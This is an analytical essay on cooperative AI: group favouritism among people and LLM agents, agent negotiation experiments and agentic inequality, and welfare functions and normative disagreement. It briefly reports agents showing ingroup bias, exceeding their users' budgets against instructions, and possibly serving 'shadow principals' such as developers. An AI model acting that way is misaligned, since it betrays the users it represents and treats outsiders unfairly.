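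Most of these clubs considered themselves apolitical. The result held when Satyanath and colleagues counted only civic clubs, such as those for chess, hiking, music and animal breeding. Both "bonding" groups, which reinforce existing social divisions, and "bridging" groups, which bring different people together, predicted faster growth of the party. The political scientist Robert Putnam, who distinguishes the two types, expected the harm to come from bonding groups. Party members apparently used club life to spread their message and win people's trust. Between 1925 and 1928 in particular, the same number of existing members was followed by more new ones in places with more clubs.

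Towns with many clubs may have differed from other towns in ways that also made people join the Nazi Party. Satyanath and colleagues accounted for population, religion and the share of blue-collar workers. They also looked at how active each town's gymnasts and singers had been in the 1860s, when such associations were largely liberal. Towns where they had been active had more clubs in the 1920s and more people joining the party. This makes it unlikely that the clubs simply reflected existing Nazi sympathies. It proves causation only if the older associations affected party membership solely through the later clubs, and Satyanath and colleagues ask readers to treat this part of the analysis with caution.

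The link was strong in German states with unstable governments. It was small and statistically insignificant in Prussia, which had a fairly stable democratic government and contained about half of the towns studied. There was no link in the other stable states. Satyanath and colleagues suggest that working institutions limited the harmful effects of club life.

These findings weaken the argument that inclusive, everyday cooperation will favour broadly beneficial groups, because a chess club that admits everyone also admits people recruiting for harmful groups. They do not refute the hypothesis. The comparison is between towns in one country, so it cannot show whether Germany as a whole would have been better off with fewer clubs, and it leaves out whatever good the clubs did.

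### Helping insiders without hurting outsiders

If people cooperate within a group because they want to hurt another group, more cooperative skill will probably lead to more harm, but outsiders have less to fear if the members only want to help each other. In most conflicts we cannot tell these motives apart, because the same act helps one side and hurts the other.

*“Ingroup Love” and “Outgroup Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2007) uses a game that separates these two motives. Members of two groups each received some money and decided how much to contribute to either of two pools. Both pools benefited the member's own group at a personal cost, but one also took something from the other group. People contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When they could talk within their group beforehand, they cooperated more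 with each other but did not compete more with the other group. This supports the hypothesis, because communication is a cooperative skill.

Unlike the players, who had a harmless way to help their own side, Anna and Ben cannot clear any of the ditch without sending more water to Carol. They could flood her garden even if they wish her well.

The groups in such experiments may also have little reason to dislike each other. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) therefore studied fans of football clubs and supporters of political parties. They too were generally reluctant to harm the other side, unless they saw the division as a moral one. Weisel and Böhm then changed the game so that players could benefit their own group either with or without helping the other. In this version, stronger enmity led people to withhold help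 from the other group. Cooperation may therefore exclude outsiders from its benefits even if few people would try to hurt them. Giving people a way to help may itself reduce hostility. *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that people were less inclined to harm the other group when they had the chance to help it.

Punishment, which often sustains cooperation, can be just as selective. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006) studied people who could punish someone for harming another person by violating a norm. They protected victims who belonged to their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency from punishers in their own group, and violations were more common when the punisher belonged to the offender's group. Neighbours who would shame Ben for breaking his promise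 to Anna might therefore do much less for Carol if they regarded her as an outsider.

### Group favouritism among AI agents

AI agents can also treat outsiders differently. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) cites 2025 work by Hu and colleagues that documented social identity biases in many language models. In the 2026 experiments, researchers mixed agents from different model families and labelled each agent with its family. The agents cooperated less well when they could see the labels. The researchers also gave some agents false labels, which let them attribute the effect to the label rather than the underlying model.

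Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied where such favouritism comes from. She put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made separate decisions under different conditions. Chen did this with 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests with three Claude models from Anthropic.

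When agents lost nothing by giving, a bare label was often enough to produce strong favouritism. When they could keep points for themselves, the label mattered much less. Its median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 among the twelve models that had shown a clear effect. What the agents had seen in earlier rounds now mattered more. In 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, it added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism, and the agents extended that favouritism to strangers with the same label.

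The history also made most agents more generous. Almost all the models kept fewer than 3 of their ten points with it, compared with between 3.4 and 8.7 without it, depending on the model. But many of the newer models gave nothing to the other group after seeing each group favour itself. A test that measured only how much the agents shared would have recorded a large improvement in cooperation even though the outsider received no points.

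Chen then replaced the real history with scripts. When the agents saw everyone divide points evenly, favouritism nearly disappeared. When they saw their own group favour the other side, they did so too, on all 15 models. GPT-6 Astra had divided its points evenly in nearly every ordinary run, but after a script in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. After the same script, Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group less than 1 point more, although it did follow its group in favouring the other side.

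The game is artificial, and on some of the smaller models a plainer prompt removed the effect of history altogether. Still, Chen's explanation that agents copy the behaviour they observe in their group offers some hope, since it suggests that a population that starts out fair may stay that way. But a biased population may become very good at cooperating without becoming fairer, because agents can learn bad norms too.

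### When almost perfect alignment is not enough

So far, most of the risks have come from successful cooperation. But a lack of cooperative skill can also be disastrous for outsiders, as a simple example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows. Two AI agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part, and its users care only about the overall quality.

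Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chooses a lower quality than the other agent, or 2 if they choose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one drops to 6, the service drops to 6, but that agent gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other gets 6 and would do better by dropping as well. From any equal level above 0, an agent gains 1 by going one step lower, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each then gets 2, and the users get the worst possible service. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that common learning methods, in which each agent considers only its own payoff, would lead to the same outcome.

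The same slide can start even when the agents' goals are closer to the users' goals. If quality varies in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.03 is enough. A developer who examined each agent separately would find that its goal was almost entirely about quality. So making each agent's goals nearly right is not enough to make the whole system safe.

Here, cooperative skill greatly benefits people outside the game. If one agent could promise to provide quality 7 on condition that the other did, the service would go from worst to best. This cooperation is safe for the users because the two payoffs always add up to twice the overall quality plus 4, so the agents can raise their joint payoff only by improving the service. The two sellers, by contrast, could raise their joint profit by taking money from buyers, so the same ability to keep promises made outsiders worse off. Conitzer and Oesterheld accept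 that cooperation is not always wanted, and point out that some safety methods rely on AI systems competing with each other.

### Conditions for the hypothesis

The hypothesis is most plausible when whatever raises the cooperating parties' joint payoff also helps everyone else. This is probably true when governments share early news of an outbreak, but it is not true when sellers fix prices. Tests of cooperative ability would have to reflect this difference. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy for testing language models, was designed to make skilled play "globally cooperative", with little need to betray other players or collude at their expense.

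When interests diverge, outsiders need enough skill to bargain, enough organisation to use it, and something to bargain with. If Carol has an enforceable right to a dry garden, the farmers will clear the ditch only when they can afford to cover her loss, which they can if the flooding is mild but not if it is severe. The total is 1 with mild flooding and 0 with severe flooding, the same as when she had to pay the farmers to stop, but now she never ends up worse off. Widespread skill may be enough to raise the total, but Carol needs something like a right to ensure that she shares in it or at least doesn't lose.

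For people to benefit on the whole, widespread cooperative skill also has to avoid making conflicts much more decisive or destructive. Otherwise, losses from fighting could cancel out the gains from cooperation. Someone also has to restrain groups that cooperate for harmful ends, as the more stable German states apparently did for a while. Better cooperative ability doesn't automatically produce institutions that can do this, although people may need it to build them.

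The word "large" raises another difficulty. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a betrayal travels through a social network, so someone who cheats one person can lose the cooperation of others. In the model, as conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to no one. If real societies have similar thresholds, small improvements might achieve almost nothing until one of them has a large effect, and early trials of cooperative AI could be a very poor guide to its later effects.

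A direct test would raise the cooperative ability of a whole population and then measure everyone's welfare, which none of these studies did. Researchers could come closer by introducing negotiation software in some towns before others and also recording what happened to the people who did not use it.

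## Who gains when some people have better AI agents than others?

The hypothesis that cooperative skill does more good than harm covers only gains that are broadly distributed. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, may not be, because they cost money to run and the best ones usually cost the most. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for the gaps in power and outcomes that can arise when some people have fewer or worse AI agents than others, or none. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund the paper, and Lewis Hammond, one of the paper's four authors, works there.

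### Access, quality and number

People lack access to AI agents if none are sold where they live, if the law forbids them, if they cannot afford one, or if they cannot use one in their own language. A working agent needs both a language model and software that connects the model to other systems, and Sharp and colleagues note that only a few companies provide this software.

An agent's quality includes its knowledge, reasoning, speed, reliability and ability to use databases and other software. It also includes disposition, since an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

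The number of agents someone has matters because agents can work in parallel. A company with a thousand agents can ask a thousand suppliers for a quote at once, while a household with one agent has to ask them one at a time. Several less capable agents may outperform a single better one, but similar agents soon duplicate each other's work, and the benefit of adding more then falls sharply.

Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier technological divides. First, someone who runs many agents directs something like a workforce rather than just using a better tool. Second, agents compete with each other directly. Anna's faster internet connection usually doesn't make Ben's worse, but if her agent bargains with his over the price of a pump, every pound it gains for her comes from him.

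Like AI agents, lawyers and brokers act for their clients and compete directly, and wealthy people have long hired better ones. Sharp and colleagues accept that societies tolerate large inequalities of this kind, and they leave open whether a stricter standard should apply to agents. Agents may differ from lawyers only in degree, but the difference could be large. A good lawyer has limited time, while a company can copy a good negotiating agent and use it in thousands of disputes that are each too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

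### What happens when unequal agents bargain

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies as early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out. Three of these studies are experiments, and they differ on what makes an agent weak.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated a market in which one language model bought and another sold. They tried nine models in both roles, with real products ranging from electronics to houses. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost and only the buyer had its user's budget. The agents exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds.

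Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bargain with a copy of itself as a baseline. They then replaced one side with a weaker model and compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weaker buyers paid about 1 to 2 per cent more than the baseline, and weaker sellers received about 7 to 14 per cent less. Because the sellers' costs had not changed, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their prices.

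Some agents also ignored their instructions and overspent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did this most often, exceeding its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Overspending was more common when budgets were low, so it would mostly hurt people with little to spare. But agents with large budgets bargained less hard, and some told the seller how much they had and then paid more than the retail price. The simulation had no human users, so we don't know whether they would have noticed any of this.

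Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Each employee received 100 dollars and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed, or which version's trades would be carried out.

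For the same item, an Opus agent earned on average $2.68 more as a seller than a Haiku agent, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These gaps were about 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price gaps may be too large if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, and that the participants were volunteers from its own staff.

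Participants then rated the fairness of the deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic concludes that people on the losing side might not realise they are worse off.

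The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. With only 28 people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference for Opus, and the result did lean that way. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku users' losses in the two roles could also have cancelled out in the average. On the other hand, the participants saw their results from all four runs side by side, whereas an ordinary customer sees one price and can't know what a better agent would have got.

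The third experiment found large differences between people even though no one had a better model. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could sell elsewhere for 18,000 dollars and the buyer could buy elsewhere for 22,000, so they had 4,000 dollars to divide if they agreed and nothing if they didn't. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that depended on how well their agents did.

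Outcomes varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated directly. Imas and colleagues found that differences in the instructions explained about 63 per cent of the variation, and that people's measured characteristics explained about 17 per cent, although the agents had no information about who had written their instructions. Using better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it may be a new source of inequality. However, it may not favour the same groups as before. According to Bronevetsky (2026), who summarised Imas's talk on the study, the gap between men's and women's results in person was reversed when they used agents.

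In Anthropic's market, by contrast, the model affected results but the instructions seemed not to. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' initial asking prices. This may be because Claude interviewed everyone and turned their answers into instructions, which could have hidden the differences in skill that showed up when people had to write a whole strategy themselves. If so, a good interview might help some users as much as a better model would.

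### Results with newer models

The gap persists among more recent models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 earned 931 dollars selling to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned 680 when the roles were reversed. General ability does not fully explain the results, because some companies' models tended to favour the buyer and so earned less when selling. Gemini-3-Pro earned 587 dollars selling to Qwen3-Max, which earned only 315 in the reverse case.

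An agent may also have an advantage because it knows more. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a supplier's agent that knew the most a purchaser would pay and used this to steer the negotiation. *The Automated but Risky Game* found something similar when buyers revealed their budgets. However, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that information about the other side did not reliably help the agent that had it. Those agents were bargaining over several issues, and they mostly understood what the other side wanted but failed to coordinate their concessions over many turns. When only the price is being negotiated, perhaps an agent just needs to know the most the buyer would pay and start close to it.

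### How the weaker party can gain or lose

All these gaps are differences between agents, so they do not show whether someone with a weak agent is worse off than they would be with no agents at all.

Suppose Anna and Ben trade with each other all year, and each trade creates 10 pounds of value for them to share. Their agents close 100 trades, but Anna's agent is better and gets her 60 per cent of the value, so she ends up with 600 pounds and Ben with 400. Without agents, they would have split the value evenly but made fewer trades, because finding and agreeing on each one takes time.

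| Trades closed without agents | Each would get | Anna's change with agents | Ben's change with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 350 | +250 | +50 |
| 80 | 400 | +200 | 0 |
| 90 | 450 | +150 | −50 |

If they would have closed 70 trades by themselves, the agents make both better off but leave Anna with 200 pounds more than Ben. If they would have closed 90, Ben loses 50 pounds. The total still rises from 900 to 1,000 pounds, so Anna could pay him 50 and keep 100 of her gain, but her agent has no reason to suggest it. Ben breaks even if they would have closed 80. In general, he gains only if his share of the value with agents is larger than half the ratio of trades without agents to trades with them.

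Both Zhu's simulation and Anthropic's price estimates measure something like the difference between 400 and the 500 Ben would get if the agents were equally good. Whether Ben is at 70 trades or 90 depends on how much extra value agents create. If they create none, any move away from an even split makes someone worse off. The evidence on how much they create is mixed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and statistical programs in the same bargaining game and found that similar totals could come from very different behaviour. People made concessions out of fairness, while language models accepted most offers.

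*From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but seldom came close to the maximum joint value. The Claude model did best, coming close in 21.2 per cent of tasks, but only 8.5 per cent of its results were both efficient and fair by the study's measure. These totals exclude the time people save by not haggling, which may be worth a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 46 per cent of respondents said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used.

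If Ben would do better without agents, he could try to go back to trading in person, but this works only while Anna is still willing to meet him. Once she and everyone else trade through agents, he can no longer get his 450 pounds and must choose between a weak agent and no trade. He might not realise he has lost anything, because each of the 100 trades leaves him better off than no trade would.

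### What might protect people with weaker agents

One proposal is to guarantee everyone a decent agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss this idea as "universal basic agency". It treats access to agents as a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for something people need whatever they want to do with their lives. A government could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones.

This would help people who have no agent, but it would not stop others from buying a better one. Someone would have to decide how good the basic agent should be and raise the standard as the best agents improved. A single public provider could also leave users with no alternative. Upgrading may benefit shoppers little. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, replacing a weak buyer agent with DeepSeek-R1 saved only about 2 per cent when the seller also used DeepSeek-R1. If the used-car results hold more widely,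 people with the same model would still get very different deals depending on their instructions, so they would also need help instructing their agents.

Another possibility, mentioned by Pattison and colleagues, is to give agents credentials so that a user's agent could deal only with others of similar ability. This requires a trustworthy measure of bargaining ability, which may be hard to produce because performance can depend on the situation. A model that does badly as a seller may do better as a buyer, and an agent with information about the other side's limit may beat a more capable one. A company could also still gain an advantage by using many modest agents, each with an honest credential.

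Matching also reduces the number of people Ben can trade with. If he gets an even split but makes only 75 trades, he gets 375 pounds, less than the 400 he got from trading with Anna's better agent. He needs more than 80 trades to benefit. A shopper who wants something from a large retailer may have no suitable match, unless the law makes the retailer use a weaker agent for that customer.

Agents could also have a duty to serve only their users. Pattison and colleagues compare this to the duties of loyalty, care and obedience that human agents owe the people they represent. An agent that collected data for its developer while shopping for Ben would break that duty. But Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that many systems may also reflect the aims of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and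 advertisers. Ben would struggle to tell whether his agent had recommended a seller because the offer was good or because the seller had paid the agent's developer.

Making agents loyal to their users does not make the agents equal either. If Anna's agent serves only Anna, it will try to get her more than 60 per cent. It will also ignore Carol's garden unless Anna cares about it. A rule that protects users from their own agents could therefore leave outsiders no better off.

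### Agents against today's inequalities

The trading example assumes that people split the value evenly when they bargain for themselves. An even split was the most common result when people negotiated directly over the used car, but they had equal information and none of them sold cars for a living. Real customers often face a company that knows far more than they do and has written the contract in advance.

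Suppose Anna is a professional dealer. Without agents, she and Ben close 90 trades. Anna gets 630 pounds, or 70 per cent of the value, and Ben gets 270. With agents, Anna gets 600 pounds and Ben gets 400. Her agent is still better than his, but Ben is 130 pounds better off and the gap between them has shrunk from 360 pounds to 200.

Pattison and colleagues expect benefits of this kind. An agent could compare prices, challenge unfair charges, cancel subscriptions and handle paperwork for people who could never afford a lawyer or a personal assistant. It could make it easier to leave an online platform, and it could find other users with the same complaint and help them act together. Help with acting together would benefit the buyers facing two colluding sellers, because there were too many buyers to organise themselves. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that agentic inequality is a concern,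 but consider it an open question whether it is more troubling than existing inequalities.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help people who start at a disadvantage. Sharp and colleagues cite studies of individual companies in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but they caution that this may not continue once agents manage whole tasks by themselves. The studies also measured how much work people did, and writing faster does not usually leave a colleague worse off, whereas negotiating better can leave the other side with less.

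Companies that benefit from the present arrangement can also protect it. Many platforms forbid automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agents. Pattison and colleagues argue that people entitled to use a service should normally be allowed to use it through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild et al. (2026) expect that how agents communicate will determine how widely AI opens up economic opportunity. A shopping agent that can reach only the sellers a platform has approved will do little to weaken that platform.

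The people who have the advantage now may also be the ones who can buy the best agents. If Anna the dealer gets an agent that takes 80 per cent of the value from 100 trades, she ends up with 800 pounds and Ben with 200, 70 pounds less than he got when he bargained with her in person.

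## How should gains to some be weighed against losses to others?

Anna the dealer gains 170 pounds from her better agent, and Ben loses 70. Economists have several standards for weighing her gain against his loss, and whether the change counts as an improvement can depend on which one we use.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Suppose the delivery firms in a town let their AI agents swap parcels, so that one van serves each street instead of four. The firms gain £100,000 a month. Their self-employed drivers, who now have fewer rounds, lose £40,000 a month.

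The swap is not a Pareto improvement, because the drivers lose. This standard in effect gives every loser a veto, even if the firms gained a million pounds and one driver lost a single pound. It also doesn't settle who should get what. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, point out that there are typically many outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that these outcomes divide the benefits differently.

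The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is less strict. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The firms could pay the drivers 40 and keep 60, so the swap passes. Clearing the ditch passes when the flooding is mild but not when it is severe. Price-fixing by the two sellers fails because the buyers lose more than the sellers gain. The test is attractive because it separates the size of the total from how it is divided, and a government can change the division later through taxes.

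But the test requires only that the firms could pay the drivers, not that they do. If they don't, the drivers still lose 40, and the test doesn't settle whether anyone owes them anything. Defenders sometimes reply that gains and losses even out over many changes. If each party were equally likely to gain 100 or lose 40, it would gain 30 per change on average, and everyone could reasonably accept an occasional uncompensated loss. But if the drivers lose every time, they lose 400 over ten changes. People whose agents are consistently weaker than everyone else's may also lose repeatedly.

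The test also gives every pound equal weight, whoever has it. A pound probably matters more to a driver than to a firm's shareholders. If it matters three times as much, the drivers' loss is equivalent to 120 of the firms' pounds, which is more than the firms gain. The loss and the gain are equal if a pound matters two and a half times as much to the drivers. So a change can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and still reduce total benefit, if we measure benefit by how much people's lives improve.

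Compensation also costs money to arrange. Someone has to work out which drivers lost rounds because of the swap and how much each lost. If this costs more than the 60 the firms have to spare, they can't compensate the drivers in practice.

### The sum, the worst-off and the product

A welfare function is a rule that turns the gains and losses of several people into one ranking of outcomes. To apply one to the parcels, we need to know how much each side starts with. We assume the firms start with 300 and the drivers with 100, and treat each side as a single party.

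| Outcome | Firms | Drivers | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 300 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 30,000 |
| Swap without payment | 400 | 60 | 460 | 60 | 24,000 |
| Swap with a payment of 50 | 350 | 110 | 460 | 110 | 38,500 |

The swap is an improvement by the sum of benefits whether or not the firms pay, but by the position of the worst-off only if they do. It is also an improvement by the Nash product, which multiplies the parties' benefits, only if the firms pay. Whether the product rises depends on the proportional change in each party's benefit. Without payment, the firms' income rises by a third but the drivers' falls by two fifths, so the product falls by a fifth.

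Each of these rules has a weakness. The sum is the same in the last two rows, although the drivers have almost twice as much in one as in the other. The worst-off rule would reject the swap even if the firms gained 10,000 and the drivers lost 1. The product is a compromise, but it becomes very sensitive when someone has almost nothing. If the drivers' income fell to zero, the product would be zero no matter how much the firms gained.

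All three belong to one family, the power means. For n people with benefits x₁ to xₙ, all above zero, the power mean is

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where p is a number that the decision-maker chooses. If p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the smallest benefit counts. The lower p is, the more weight goes to people who have less. According to Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, only the power means meet several standard conditions together. Swapping two people's names should not matter, for example, and neither should measuring everyone's benefits in pence instead of pounds.

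The verdict on the unpaid swap changes when p is about 0.38, so someone who chose 0.5 would accept it and someone who chose 0.3 would reject it. It is hard to imagine an argument that would settle which of them is right. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can sometimes lead to very different policies.

They solve this by calculating a short list of policies such that, for every value of p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy scores reasonably close to the best possible. They tried this on a health programme whose staff could contact only some of the participants. Three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60 per cent of the best score, and each helped different age groups and levels of education. The staff can then compare three concrete plans instead of debating the value of p, though they still have to decide whom to help.

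### When two fair rules clash

The discussion so far has involved one planner choosing between rules. AI agents raise a further problem because different people may build them to follow different rules.

Suppose Anna and Ben want to hire a digger together, and the hire company will come only if both book the same week. If they both book the early week, Anna gets 4 and Ben gets 1. If they both book the late week, each gets 2. If they book different weeks, both get 0. These payoffs come from a game in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

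| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both book the early week | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both book the late week | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A fair coin decides (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They book different weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The early week has the higher sum, and the late week is better for the worst-off. The Nash product is 4 for both, but choosing between them with a fair coin that both can see raises it to 4.5. If the early week comes up with probability q, the product of their average payoffs is (2 + 2q)(2 − q), which is highest when q is one half. The coin also gives each of them three quarters of the most they could get. Another well-known rule, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, requires these fractions to be equal.

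The advantage of the coin depends on when we measure it. Once the coin has landed, they have either 4 and 1 or 2 and 2, and the product is 4 in both cases. If they hire a digger once, the coin may seem pointless by this standard. If they hire one every year, their average payoffs approach 3 and 1.5, which have a product of 4.5. Kim and colleagues draw the same distinction between averaging the welfare score of each run and scoring people's average results, and note that the second suits repeated decisions.

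Stastny and colleagues call this kind of clash normative disagreement, meaning disagreement over which principle to use when choosing among outcomes that benefit every party. Anna can defend the early week because it produces the most, and Ben can defend the late week because it is equal. This differs from cheating because neither is trying to benefit without contributing.

Normative disagreement does not arise in the ditch game, because "both clear" is the only outcome that anyone would call cooperation. It does not arise in a symmetric conflict either. If one week gave Anna 3 and Ben 2, and the other gave Anna 2 and Ben 3, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss. Not every stubborn demand counts as normative disagreement. If one option gave Anna 15 and Ben 10, and the other gave Anna 1 and Ben 11, Ben would prefer the second, but no impartial rule would support him.

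### What happened when agents followed different rules

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them up, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiator without consulting the other. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically cooperated. In games like the digger problem, cooperation fell slightly when both agents followed the same rule and sharply when they followed different ones.

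In one of the harder games, coins appear on a grid. The agents can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and one agent always gains more from these than the other. Each of the remaining coins is for one agent alone. An agent that maximises the sum of both agents' gains always goes for the shared coins. An agent that also gives weight to equality expects the one who gains less to sometimes take a coin alone, without being punished.

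A score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the best possible result by at least one of the rules. Pairs in which both agents maximised the sum scored 0.82, and pairs in which both disliked inequality scored 0.95. When the agents followed different rules, they scored 0.12 in one pair of roles and 0.92 with the roles swapped. The agents treated some of their partner's moves as cheating and retaliated, although the partner was following an impartial rule. This retaliation probably explains the low score. With the roles swapped, there may have been little to retaliate against, because the agent entitled to the extra coins was not trying to take them.

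An agent can also learn a rule that nobody chose. Another learning method in the study used no explicit welfare function. In a repeated version of the digger problem, separate training runs with this method settled on different outcomes. Each outcome was good for the pair that had trained together, but agents from different runs often failed to coordinate when they met.

Stastny and colleagues then built flexible agents that accept more than one rule. If the partner's moves don't fit the agent's current rule but fit another it accepts, the agent picks a rule again at random from its list. It punishes only moves that fit none of them. Replacing one agent in the pair that scored 0.12 with a flexible one raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced. Two flexible agents together scored 0.91.

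However, a flexible agent can put its owner at a disadvantage. If Anna's agent accepts either week and Ben's accepts only the late one, they will always get the late week. So Ben has a reason to give his agent only one rule, and so does Anna. If both do so, the digger never comes. This resembles the race to commit to 90 pounds out of 100, except that here each side can sincerely believe it is being fair.

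Stastny and colleagues show that better design cannot remove this problem entirely. Suppose each agent follows its own user's preferred rule and ensures that the other side can't gain by departing from it. Then Anna gets at most 2, which is what she would get by accepting Ben's rule, and Ben gets at most 1, which is what he would get by accepting hers. Agreeing on either rule would leave at least one of them better off and neither worse off. An agent could do better against a range of partners only by giving some of them a chance to exploit it.

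These were small games, and each agent knew exactly what the other stood to gain. Real negotiators often don't know this, so they would find it harder to tell a principled partner from a greedy one. But today's language models can discuss principles before they act, which Stastny and colleagues suggested as a direction for research. Talking could help Anna and Ben find the coin, but it would be less helpful to people who disagree about what is good.

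### Comparing one person's benefit with another's

The digger payoffs are in pounds. If they measured satisfaction instead, the size of the units and the zero point would be arbitrary. We could multiply all of Ben's numbers by 3, or add 10 to each, without changing his preferences, but this can change which week a rule selects.

| Ben's numbers | Early week | Late week | Higher sum | Better for the worst-off | Higher product of gains |
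|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | Early | Late | Equal |
| Multiplied by 3 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 6 | Late | Early | Equal |
| Increased by 10 | 4 and 11 | 2 and 12 | Early | Early | Equal |

The products for the two weeks stay equal because they use each person's gain over their fallback. When Ben's numbers rise by 10, his fallback rises too, so his gains are still 1 and 2. Multiplying his numbers by 3 triples both products.

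The table shows what each rule assumes. To use the sum, we must be able to compare one person's gains with another's losses, such as the 2 that Anna gains from the early week and the 1 that Ben loses, but we don't need to know which of them is better off overall. To use the worst-off rule, we must know who is worse off, but not by how much. The product requires neither comparison, but it requires a fallback for each person, and a different fallback can change the answer. A Pareto improvement needs no comparison between people, which is much of its appeal. The Kaldor-Hicks test compares amounts of money, so it supports a conclusion about well-being only if a pound is worth roughly the same to everyone.

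Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, use this connection to help engineers choose a rule. They require the rule to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it, and to rank any two outcomes only by how people fare in those two. Drawing on classical results by the economist Amartya Sen and others, they show that the comparisons between people we can justify then largely determine the rule. If we can compare only levels, and add a mild condition about equity, we get the worst-off rule. If we can compare only gains, we get a sum, possibly with different weights for different people. If we can compare both, several rules are possible, including an average with extra weight on whoever is worst off.

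If we can compare neither, no rule meets both conditions. Shilov and colleagues then relax the second condition by letting the ranking also depend on a fixed reference outcome, which leads to the product.

The case for the sum therefore depends on whether we can compare different people's gains. The economist John Harsanyi thought we could, by imagining ourselves in another person's position. In his best-known argument, we choose an outcome without knowing who we will be, and we have an equal chance of being each person. The early week then offers an average of 2.5 and the late week 2, so we should choose the early week. A cautious person might still prefer a certain 2 to an even chance of 4 or 1. Harsanyi could reply that if the numbers measure utility, they already include people's attitudes to risk. Sen questioned whether numbers that describe how people choose between gambles also measure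 how well off those people are.

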